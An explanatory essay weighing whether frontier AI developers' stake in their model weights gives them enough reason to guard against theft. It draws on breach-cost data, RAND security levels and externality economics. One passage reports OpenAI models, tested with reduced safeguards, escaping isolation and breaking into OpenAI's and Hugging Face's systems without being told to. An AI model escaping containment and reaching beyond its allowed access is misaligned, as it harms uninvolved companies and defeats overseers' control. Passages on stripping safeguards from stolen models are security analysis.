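# Do Valuable Model Weights Give Frontier AI Developers Enough Incentive for Security?

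## Who loses when data is stolen, and who loses when model weights are stolen

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Training produces a large file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Criminals, rival companies and foreign governments have reasons to want a copy, and developers mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on keeping them out.

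Economists have long suspected that companies spend too little on computer security, because much of the harm from a break-in falls on their customers. Model weights seem different because they are the developer's own main asset, which gives the developer a selfish reason to guard them. But a thief could also use a stolen model to attack other people, so it is unclear whether self-interest will lead the developer to protect the weights as well as everyone else would want.

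### The Equifax breach of 2017

Equifax keeps credit records on American consumers and sells reports on them to lenders. In March 2017 it received a warning about a critical flaw in a database that handled consumers' questions about their own credit files. Its security team ordered staff to install the fix within 48 hours. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the US consumer-protection regulator, the company never checked that they had done so. Several hackers got in through the flaw, found administrators' login details stored in plain text, and used them to move through the network for months. The security team did not notice suspicious traffic until July. By then the hackers had taken at least 147 million names and dates of birth, 145.5 million Social Security numbers (which Americans use to prove their identity to banks and employers) and 209,000 payment card numbers.

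The people in those records bore the risk of identity theft and could do little to undo it, since nobody can change their date of birth. Such records stay useful to criminals, who combine them with data from other breaches. The Los Angeles Times' *Data breach?* (2018) reported that a bundle with one person's name, birth date, Social Security number and account details sold for about $30 on criminal markets.

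Equifax disclosed its data breach on 7 September 2017, about six weeks after discovering it. Its shares fell 13.7% on the next trading day and at their lowest were 34.9% below their price before the announcement, according to the US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). Equifax reported that the breach, which the Council called devastating, cost it $114 million in 2017 after insurance. Its net income rose 20% that year to $587.3 million. Twelve months after the announcement, the shares had recovered almost 90% of the loss, quarterly revenue had reached a record, and the company said it had seen no mass departure of clients.

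Equifax's larger costs came later. In 2019 it agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with the FTC, a second federal regulator and 50 US states and territories. Of that, $300 million went into a fund for the victims, with up to $125 million more if their claims exceeded it, or $2 to $3 for each person whose data the hackers took. *A hack at Equifax exposed the data of 147 million people* (Barrett 2023, in *Fortune*) put the company's total expenses, including the overhaul of its management and data practices, at close to $3 billion, about five times its 2017 profit. By August 2023, however, its shares stood 34% above their price just before the breach. The breach may still have done lasting damage, because Equifax might have grown faster without it, but the company survived comfortably while its victims' Social Security numbers remained in criminal hands.

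### A breach that hurt the company more

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US health group UnitedHealth that handles billing between medical providers and insurers. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until they pay. The systems stayed offline for months, providers across the country had billing problems, and the attackers breached the data of 100 million people, according to an early count in the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

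The Change Healthcare hack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, including $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for disrupted business, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. The company had first expected costs of $1.6 billion. It also lent $9.03 billion to providers left short of money by the outage. Almost two years after the attack, it booked a further $799 million, which it tied to the loans and customer balances it expected to recover, according to The Stack's *UnitedHealth reports another $800m in ransomware losses two years on*. The 2024 cost was under 1% of the group's $400.3 billion revenue that year, but about a fifth of the $14.4 billion in net earnings reported in Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth profit falls to $14.4B in 2024*.

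UnitedHealth carried so much of the cost because the attackers shut down part of its business. The Equifax hackers copied files and left the business running. A thief who takes model weights also copies them and leaves the original in place, so in this respect weight theft resembles the Equifax breach more than the Change Healthcare attack.

### What a typical breach costs

Both cases are extreme, and most breaches cost the company far less. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the US non-profit RAND, studied 12,000 incidents from a private database that the firm Advisen had compiled for insurers. He added up what companies spent on investigations, notifying and helping customers, and legal action. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that the typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly a typical company's yearly information security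 budget, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky compared this with an estimate that companies lose 5% of revenue to fraud, and argued that they lack a strong incentive to invest more in protecting data.

In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) concluded that it often makes business sense for companies to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Romanosky, however, allowed that companies may already be spending the right amount, because their losses are in line with their other costs. That would follow only if companies bore all of the damage themselves, and the Equifax breach shows that much of it can fall on others.

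Bills also exclude losses such as customers who never come back. The Council of Economic Advisers tried to estimate these losses from share prices. It collected news of 290 incidents at 186 listed companies between January 2000 and January 2017, and for each one compared the company's shares with the whole market from the day of the news until seven days later. The companies lost 0.8% of their market value on average. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was $15 million because a few very large losses pulled the average up.

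The split by type of incident matters more for AI. The 35 breaches of personal data cost companies 0.56% of their value. The Council's explanation was that such thefts mainly harm outsiders, so investors do not punish the company much. The five thefts of intellectual property, meaning designs, formulas and other know-how, cost 6.32%, about eleven times as much. With only five cases, one or two bad ones could account for much of that figure. Still, a larger loss makes sense, because a company whose secrets are stolen may have to compete against rivals who use them. The Council added that such a theft could wipe out a small business with a single product.

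Newer figures are higher but lead to much the same conclusion. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on the successor to Romanosky's database, so it updates that work but cannot independently confirm it. The median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's revenue. The worst 5% of incidents cost more than a year's revenue, but small firms lose the most relative to their size. Among companies with revenue above $10 billion, 95% of incidents from 2015 to 2024 cost $266 million or less.

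Insurance claims provide a separate estimate, far below Cyentia's. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims that led to a payout, the median loss was $83,000, and about $283,000 for companies with revenue above $250 million. These figures are lower partly because insurers record only what a policy covers and see many small incidents that never reach the news, so they are best treated as a lower bound. All of these estimates, including Cyentia's, measure the company's losses. They include customers' losses only where a court, a regulator or a contract made the company pay.

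### What model weights are and what a thief gets

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. During training, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the settings after each batch to improve its predictions a little. The weights are the final settings, which hold whatever the model has learned.

Training a frontier model is expensive. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The weights take up terabytes, which fit on a handful of hard drives, so copying them costs almost nothing. Economists use the term "information goods" for products that are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, puts AI models in this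 class, along with books and television shows.

A thief with the weights avoids that first cost entirely. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then adapt the model to new purposes and use it without restrictions or monitoring, whereas a paying customer reaches it through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests and watch for abuse.

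That control matters because some recent models might help novices develop biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule this out. A stolen copy would not include safeguards that run on the developer's servers.

The developer may not even find out about the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek points out. Once a copy spreads, no one can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. It cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

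A thief who steals the weights does not get the training data, the engineers who know how to build the next model, or the records of how millions of customers use the current one. The thief could run the model for personal use with modest computing power, but would need data centres to sell it to the public at scale. NTIA thought that weights developers publish on purpose were unlikely to change competition at the frontier much, because rivals would still lack computing power and other resources. If that also holds for stolen weights, a developer's commercial loss could be much smaller than the cost of training suggests. However, a thief who wants the model for an attack needs neither customers nor a successor model.

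### Private loss, outside harm and the security gap

Private loss is what the company itself loses. When a burglar empties a restaurant's till, the owner loses the money, so the owner has a strong reason to consider that loss when choosing a lock.

Outside harm, which economists call an externality, is harm to anyone other than the company. For example, a burglar who steals strong painkillers from a pharmacy may sell them to teenagers who then overdose. The pharmacist's insurance covers the stolen drugs but not the harm to the teenagers.

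The security gap is the difference between the protection a company chooses and the protection that would be best if everyone's losses counted. A landlord who keeps nothing of value in the building may fit a cheap lock on the street door, although the tenants, whose laptops could be stolen, would think a better one worth the money. Equifax was in much the same position as the landlord. The 2019 settlement made it internalize part of the damage, meaning it bore a cost that would otherwise have fallen on others, but only after the breach and at a few dollars per person.

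When model weights are stolen, the developer loses something of its own, and the thief may go on to harm other people. That outside harm does not automatically create a security gap, because measures that protect the developer's assets can also protect the public. For example, a pharmacist who buys a steel door to protect the stock also keeps the drugs away from teenagers, at no cost to the public. A gap opens only where the public would want protection against thieves whom the developer has too little reason to stop.

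### The five RAND security levels

For model weights, much depends on who the attacker is. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and set out five levels of protection, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who try every target at random |
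| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level organisations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations that the top nations can run more than 100 times a year |
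| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most |

The requirements rise steeply with each level. A company can reach SL1 largely with commercial security products, cloud services and good password habits. At SL3 it has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and build two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose them. SL4 requires four such layers, and the most critical protections have to be in hardware because the company can no longer trust software alone. SL5 requires eight, with the weights on a network that has no outside connection except where customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach for anyone, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

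RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but split on SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states' most determined efforts.

Still, RAND's security levels can roughly measure the security gap. Stopping a rival that wants to sell a copy of the model mainly requires SL3, where RAND places industrial espionage, and a developer has obvious commercial reasons to do it. Stopping an intelligence agency that wants the model for cyberattacks or weapons research requires SL4 or SL5, but the developer may never lose a customer because of how the agency uses its copy. These two kinds of attacker overlap because, as the Council of Economic Advisers noted, governments back many of the companies that spy on their competitors. But if the developer's own losses justify SL3 and everyone's losses together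 would justify SL4, the gap is one level, and outsiders bear the risk from the state attackers that SL4 would have stopped.

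## The case that developers' own stake is enough

A developer with enough to lose might pay for SL4 out of self-interest, and outsiders would then face no security gap. Some people think that this is roughly what happens already, and that governments can leave the protection of model weights to the companies that own them.

According to Arnold (2025) in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, AI companies and their lobbyists, policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives argue that companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly, since they want neither Chinese domination of AI nor a technical catastrophe. Arnold is a political scientist who wants far stricter rules.

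The clearest statement from a supporter predates today's AI models and concerns computer security in general. Dourado and Brito (2012) wrote *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?* for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, when Congress was considering more than a dozen cybersecurity bills. They argued that companies know their own systems best and "should have the greatest incentives" to protect them. They thought the government should step in only if it could show that the market had failed and that its own solution would work better.

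### What AI companies have argued

AI companies and their investors have used parts of this argument, but their best-known submissions make different ones. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to protect those models against cyberattacks, write a safety and security plan and hire an outside auditor. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, called the bill unnecessary because building bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle risks to national security.

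The NTIA's 2024 inquiry into published model weights drew similar responses. OpenAI (2024) supported a voluntary and flexible approach, while the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, argued that restricting open models would slow innovation without addressing the risks. Neither claimed that developers' self-interest would keep weights safe, and a developer that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them.

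Anthropic (2024) rejected the self-interest view in a July letter on SB 1047. It wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks or bioweapons production, and that companies needed regulatory incentives to invest in safety and security. This counts against the view because the bill would have regulated Anthropic, although established companies can also gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. But the letter was about catastrophic risk in general, and a company could have too little reason to prevent misuse by its customers and still have plenty of reason to prevent theft of its weights.

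### What a developer has at stake

Dourado and Brito compare computer security to protecting a house from burglars. No law tells Americans which locks to buy, because a burglar takes the resident's own belongings. Most people install a standard deadbolt, but someone with valuable art may add a stronger lock, an alarm or even a guard. By this reasoning, a frontier developer has a stronger incentive to invest in security than Equifax did, because the developer owns the weights it protects, while Equifax held other people's data.

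OpenAI told the NTIA in 2024 that highly capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. Soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage predicted in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a training run would shortly cost more than Stuxnet, if it did not already. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

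A developer keeps its own copy after a theft, so it would not have to pay for training again. It could lose future income, and its market value is a rough measure of how much income investors expect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a price that valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A theft that destroyed 1% of that value would cost shareholders $17.5 billion. Almost every incident at a large company in Cyentia's study cost far less.

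Anthropic can also afford good security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion and says it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. To pay for that, Anthropic needs its models to keep earning money for years, which is another reason to keep them away from competitors.

A competitor with the weights could do serious damage to the developer. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) wrote in *CloakLM* that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who copied it could serve it to customers at negligible extra cost. They were presenting a defence against weight theft, so they had some reason to stress the danger.

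Other analysts think less of the value is in the weights. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) traced the company's lasting advantage to how deeply customers have built its coding product into their own systems, and estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) argued that neither cost nor secrecy was likely to keep top-performing models exclusive to their current developers, and cited a report that the software company Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million. If rivals can soon build something similar, they save less by stealing the weights, and the theft costs the developer less.

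Customers may give a developer a further reason to invest in security. Dourado and Brito use the example of lighthouses. Private companies built most British lighthouses in the 17th and 18th centuries, although economists once thought no private company would, because passing ships could use the light without paying. Harbour owners paid for the lighthouses because the ships that benefited also paid to use the harbour. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect businesses and governments that buy AI to be more cautious than consumers, so a developer that sells mainly to them has a commercial reason to be safe and secure. But a bank that asks its AI supplier about security probably cares most about its own data. The likely victims of a stolen model may not be customers, and they cannot easily join together to pay for better security.

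### Why an owner might choose better than a regulator

A developer knows where it stores its weights, which staff need them and how much a new control would slow them down. Regulators would have to learn all this from the developer. In its July letter, Anthropic pointed out that the agency SB 1047 would have created had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about which measures prevent catastrophes.

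A badly designed rule can also make security worse. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill did nothing to protect the confidential information in developers' safety reports, which a competitor or criminal might obtain through a public records request. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism that the bill required. Anthropic wanted to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, so that paperwork would not distract the people responding to an incident. These complaints are about one bill, and lawmakers could fix most of them by redrafting it.

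Regulation's slowness is harder to fix. *Critical Infrastructure, Cybersecurity, and Market Failure* summarizes a 2012 argument by the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig that regulation is especially ill-suited to a fast-changing field because its standards go out of date. Gertz and Kilcrease likewise doubt that rigid rules can keep up with AI. As for subsidies, Dourado (2012) predicted in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* that a tax credit for security spending would mostly lead companies to relabel existing staff as security personnel.

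But a company may know how to stop a foreign intelligence agency and still decide that the cost is too high, because most of the damage would fall on other people. This is why several people who distrust detailed rules still see a role for government. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend using transparency, liability, insurance and government purchasing to make companies internalize the costs of poor security. Anthropic proposed letting developers write their own plans but making them share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2024) wrote in August that the amended bill "creates real incentives" for companies to take foreseeable risks seriously.

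Developers may also know less than the government about state attackers. OpenAI argued in its letter on SB 1047 that federal defence and intelligence agencies have the expertise to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks. If the same is true of foreign hackers, those agencies can judge who is trying to break in better than a developer can, even though the developer knows its own systems best.

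### When outside harm makes no difference

Dourado and Brito accept that a cyberattack can hurt people other than the company attacked, but they argue that this outside harm may not change how much security anyone should buy. The idea comes from *Externality* (1962), by the economists Buchanan and Stubblebine.

Economists judge a decision at the margin, by the effect of doing slightly more or slightly less. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, gives the example of a keen gardener who has already spent thousands of dollars on a front garden. The neighbours enjoy it without paying, so the garden has an external benefit. Suppose a neighbour gives the gardener $20 in appreciation. If he then plants more flowers, her enjoyment was relevant to his decision. If he already has as many flowers as he wants, the money does not change the garden. Buchanan and Stubblebine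 concluded that external effects can remain even when nobody could improve on the outcome, so finding one is "not a prima facie case for intervention in all cases".

Dourado gives a deliberately simplified example about schools. Everyone benefits when other people can read and do basic arithmetic. But if pupils learn these skills by sixth grade and nobody drops out before ninth grade, paying them to stay in school longer adds nothing to that public benefit. Economists call such an external benefit inframarginal, because people produce all of it before deciding whether to continue.

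Model weights could work the same way. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, and that without protection the chance of theft is 10% a year. The table uses invented figures to show some measures the developer could add, one after another. The last two rows are alternatives, depending on whether special hardware works.

| Measure | Cost per year | Chance of theft per year | Developer's expected saving | Everyone's expected saving, including the developer's |
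|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give fewer staff access | $50 million | falls from 10% to 2% | $800 million | $4 billion |
| Monitor the network constantly | $60 million | falls from 2% to 1% | $100 million | $500 million |
| Add special hardware, if it does not work | $100 million | stays at 1% | $0 | $0 |
| Add special hardware, if it works | $100 million | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $50 million | $250 million |

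The developer will buy the first two measures because each saves the developer more than it costs. If the hardware does not work, nobody should buy it. Outsiders still face a 1% chance each year of losing $40 billion, an expected loss of $400 million a year, but making the developer responsible for that loss would not reduce it. Even if the outside harm were ten times larger, the developer should buy the same protection.

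Even if the hardware works, the developer will refuse to buy it, because it would cost $100 million and save the developer only $50 million. It would save everyone together $250 million, so the public would want the developer to buy it. In this case, the harm to outsiders creates a security gap.

### What would have to be true of AI security

The self-interest argument can therefore hold even if outside harm is large, as long as no measure beyond the protection developers would buy for themselves is worth its cost, even counting everyone's losses.

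Two opposite opinions among RAND's experts would both support the view that developers' own stake is enough. If SL3 keeps everyone out, a developer that buys it to stop rivals also protects the public from spies, at no extra cost. If nothing can seriously hinder the strongest states, more spending would not help against them, and a rule requiring it would waste money. The argument fails if SL4 would stop intelligence agencies that can get past SL3 but costs more than the developer's own losses justify.

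Dourado qualifies the argument, which works best when companies can buy security in small amounts. When they have to buy it in large steps, he notes, external benefits that would otherwise be irrelevant can sometimes matter. Moving from SL3 to SL4 is a large step, and a developer may find it too expensive for its own purposes even though it would be worth the money for everyone together.

Dourado relied partly on evidence that ordinary companies take security seriously. In a 2004 survey of financial firms, 63% had raised their security budgets over the previous year. The researcher Kevin Soo Hoo estimated that companies spent too much on security, because it earned a lower return than their other technology investments. Dourado conceded that nobody can tell from a budget alone whether it is the right size, and he claimed only that the evidence of a market failure was weak. More than a decade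 later, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, still thought that advocates of cybersecurity regulation had "substantial homework" to do on the economics.

Dourado's best point was that critics rarely named a worthwhile precaution that companies were neglecting. If companies did not know what else to do, a stronger incentive would not help them much, and a government could do more good by funding research. This argument is less persuasive for model weights because RAND has since published a detailed list of measures for each security level. Critics of the list would have to show that the measures developers have not adopted are ineffective or cost too much. Some states are regulating anyway, and Nee reports in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois will require large developers to protect their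 weights against theft starting in January 2027. If the self-interest view is right, the law will either require what developers already do or make them pay for protection that is not worth having.

A developer might also protect outsiders because it cares about them, whatever its commercial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Concern for outsiders could narrow the gap, but it is a different argument from self-interest, and the duty to balance does not set a level of security spending.

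If its premises hold, the self-interest argument shows that forcing developers to spend more on protecting their weights would do more harm than good. It does not show that the weights are safe or that a theft would hurt only the developer. Buchanan and Stubblebine's reasoning is sound, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a theft would cost the developer and whether stronger protection would stop more thieves at a reasonable price.

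Developers' incentive also depends on whether they expect a theft to harm them. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a hack, which could then harm national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation.

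## The case that the worst harms fall on other people

A foreign intelligence agency that copied a developer's weights could secretly run the model in its own data centres. The harm would fall on the people it later used the model against, who might never learn where the tool came from.

People who expect developers to underprotect their weights worry most about thefts like this one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, says the consequences of a theft would go "far beyond" the company's lost competitive advantage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Both arguments can hold even if developers guard sensibly against thieves who might hurt their business.

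### A tool for a rival state

An intelligence agency could use a stolen model to find flaws in other countries' software and break into their networks. The victims would include governments, armed forces, companies and the people who depend on them. Arnold, the political scientist who wants far stricter rules, thinks attacks on financial markets and critical infrastructure could quickly harm Americans. In the longer run, he fears that China could gain military and economic superiority if it reached human-level AI first, through its own research or theft. He compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs, but does not estimate what a theft would cost.

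In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into US government systems, as Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The company had a chance to notice the hackers because they were using its own service. It could not have monitored a stolen copy running on their own computers.

A developer could still suffer if someone traced an attack to its model. According to AI Frontiers, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new US plants stalled until 2013. AI Frontiers expects an AI disaster to have a similar effect. AI companies have good reason to fear such rules, but the rules would also apply to competitors, so the developer whose weights leaked would bear only part of the burden. A developer could also spend heavily on security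 and still face strict rules because a competitor had not.

### A model without its safeguards

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes the result.

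An accident in 2026 gives some idea of what a frontier model can do with weaker safeguards. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The models had taken little of value, mainly the answers to a hacking test.

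The accident shows that a frontier model can harm a company that has nothing to do with running it. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, so it doesn't show how likely a theft is. But a thief could choose more damaging targets, and would have no reason to tell the victims whose model had harmed them.

Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Some of that evidence comes from AI companies' own security teams, who cannot see what happens on a thief's computers.

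Biological weapons are the extreme case, because an engineered pandemic would kill people with no connection to the developer. The developer's staff and shareholders would be in danger too, and the company might not survive. But a company can't lose more than it has, even if a court holds it liable for every death, and the damage from a bad pandemic could far exceed that. It is very uncertain how much a stolen model would raise the chance of such an attack, because the companies' own tests were inconclusive.

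### A lost national lead

A theft could also help one country catch up with another. An AI Frontiers essay put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, and noted that it required chips that US export controls aim to keep from rivals. Stealing a finished model could therefore be much more attractive than building one. To catch up fully, a thief would have to take a model before its release, since released models are already months old. The essay's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could then use its larger energy supply and its willingness to build quickly to overtake the United States.

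The best evidence on how much stolen weights would help a rival comes from distillation, a cheaper kind of copying in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. It transfers part of the original's ability without the weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had taken billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded that this made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper and threatened US technological leadership, but they did not say how many months or dollars it saved. Stolen weights would probably help more, because the thief would get all of the model's ability, though the more a rival can learn through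 distillation, the less it gains from a theft.

A developer whose weights were stolen would bear only some of this harm. It could lose customers to a foreign company with a better model, but the theft would also shrink the lead of other American developers, and the US government would lose whatever military advantage that lead had given it.

It is less clear whether the world as a whole would lose. A Chinese company's gain hurts its American competitors but may benefit its own customers, so part of the harm is only a transfer between countries. The strongest reason for outsiders to care is Arnold's fear that China would monopolize global power.

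### A harder race

A developer that is well ahead can delay a release for more safety tests, but it may feel unable to if a stolen model puts a rival just behind it. Opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI already worry about its effect on competition with China, as Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models*, and a theft would strengthen their argument. OpenAI wants developers and governments to act together so that safety keeps pace with capabilities, but that cooperation would be harder if a rival had just caught up by stealing a model.

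The developer would feel the pressure of competition, but it could respond by rushing its testing, which would pass the extra risk on to everyone exposed to its models. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of what people say about competition rather than the effects of any theft.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret, protects bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their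 most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

Anthropic had published a different result days earlier, about theoretical weaknesses in two newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Much less is known about the secret findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the US government sees no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

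If someone stole the findings and could turn them into a working attack, the main victims would be people and organisations still using the affected cryptography. Some would be exposed even if they switched the next day, because nobody can retrieve messages that a foreign government has already recorded. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

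Anthropic and OpenAI would be safer than most organisations because they plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, starting with critical ones. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's target is 2029 and the US government's is 2030. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security vendor, told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff. For several years, a thief might therefore be able to attack a water company or a small hospital with a method that no longer worked on the company that discovered it.

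The companies also don't sell the findings, so their theft would embarrass the companies and damage their relations with the government, but it would not help a competitor win customers. Theft of the models would harm the companies much more. It would also harm the public more, because the thief could use the models to look for further weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on cryptography, but a thief could try to remove those safeguards.

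However, a third company might make such findings without theft, since two companies made theirs independently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study in which Chinese models helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies for protecting information against future computers. These weaknesses may have nothing to do with the secret findings, but they suggest that a theft would give a rival state only a temporary head start. Outsiders cannot judge how long it would last because, as Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

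The companies restricted access to something whose theft would mostly have hurt other people, which is some evidence that developers do not ignore harm to outsiders. But they were consulting the government closely, so it is hard to tell how much they would have done on their own. It is also hard to tell whether the tighter security would stop a state attacker.

### Why a more valuable model need not close the gap

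The abilities customers pay for are often the ones that make a stolen copy of a model dangerous. Mathematical skill, for example, helps a model write good software and also helps it find weaknesses in cryptography. As models improve, developers have more to lose, but stolen copies often become more dangerous too, so the security gap may not close by itself.

In the earlier invented example, the developer refused to pay $100 million a year for special hardware that would save it only $50 million. Suppose better models triple the cost of a theft, to $30 billion for the developer and $120 billion for everyone else. The hardware would then save the developer $150 million a year, so it would buy the hardware and that gap would close.

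But suppose a stronger measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 0.5% to 0.25%. Before the models improved, it would have saved everyone, including the developer, a total of $125 million in expected losses, so it was not worth buying. Now it would save them $375 million. The developer's share of that is only $75 million, so it won't buy the measure, and there is a new gap between the security it buys and the security worth buying for everyone.

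This holds only if a stronger measure is worth buying. If the hardware were the last useful protection, the developer's growing stake would have closed the gap for good. The gap would also narrow if the developer's losses grew faster than everyone else's. But they might well grow more slowly, because a new ability, such as finding flaws in cryptography, can sharply increase the harm to others before the developer earns much from it. Thieves would also try harder. AI Frontiers expects models that can do AI research to be vastly more valuable to them.

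Many people in the field doubt that commercial motives will be enough. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They concluded that no single company can handle the threats AI labs face from states, and called for public investment in security that companies "cannot justify commercially". Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs and governments, so they could profit from that advice. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the paper for bias.

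AI Frontiers adds that some security work, such as fixing bugs in free software that every lab uses, benefits the whole industry. Each company is tempted to leave this work to the others, no matter how valuable its own model is.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which tells potential shareholders what could go wrong, devotes 69,800 words to risks, about 30% of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found that the filing covers catastrophic risk, job losses and rogue AI agents, but only as possible costs to Anthropic.

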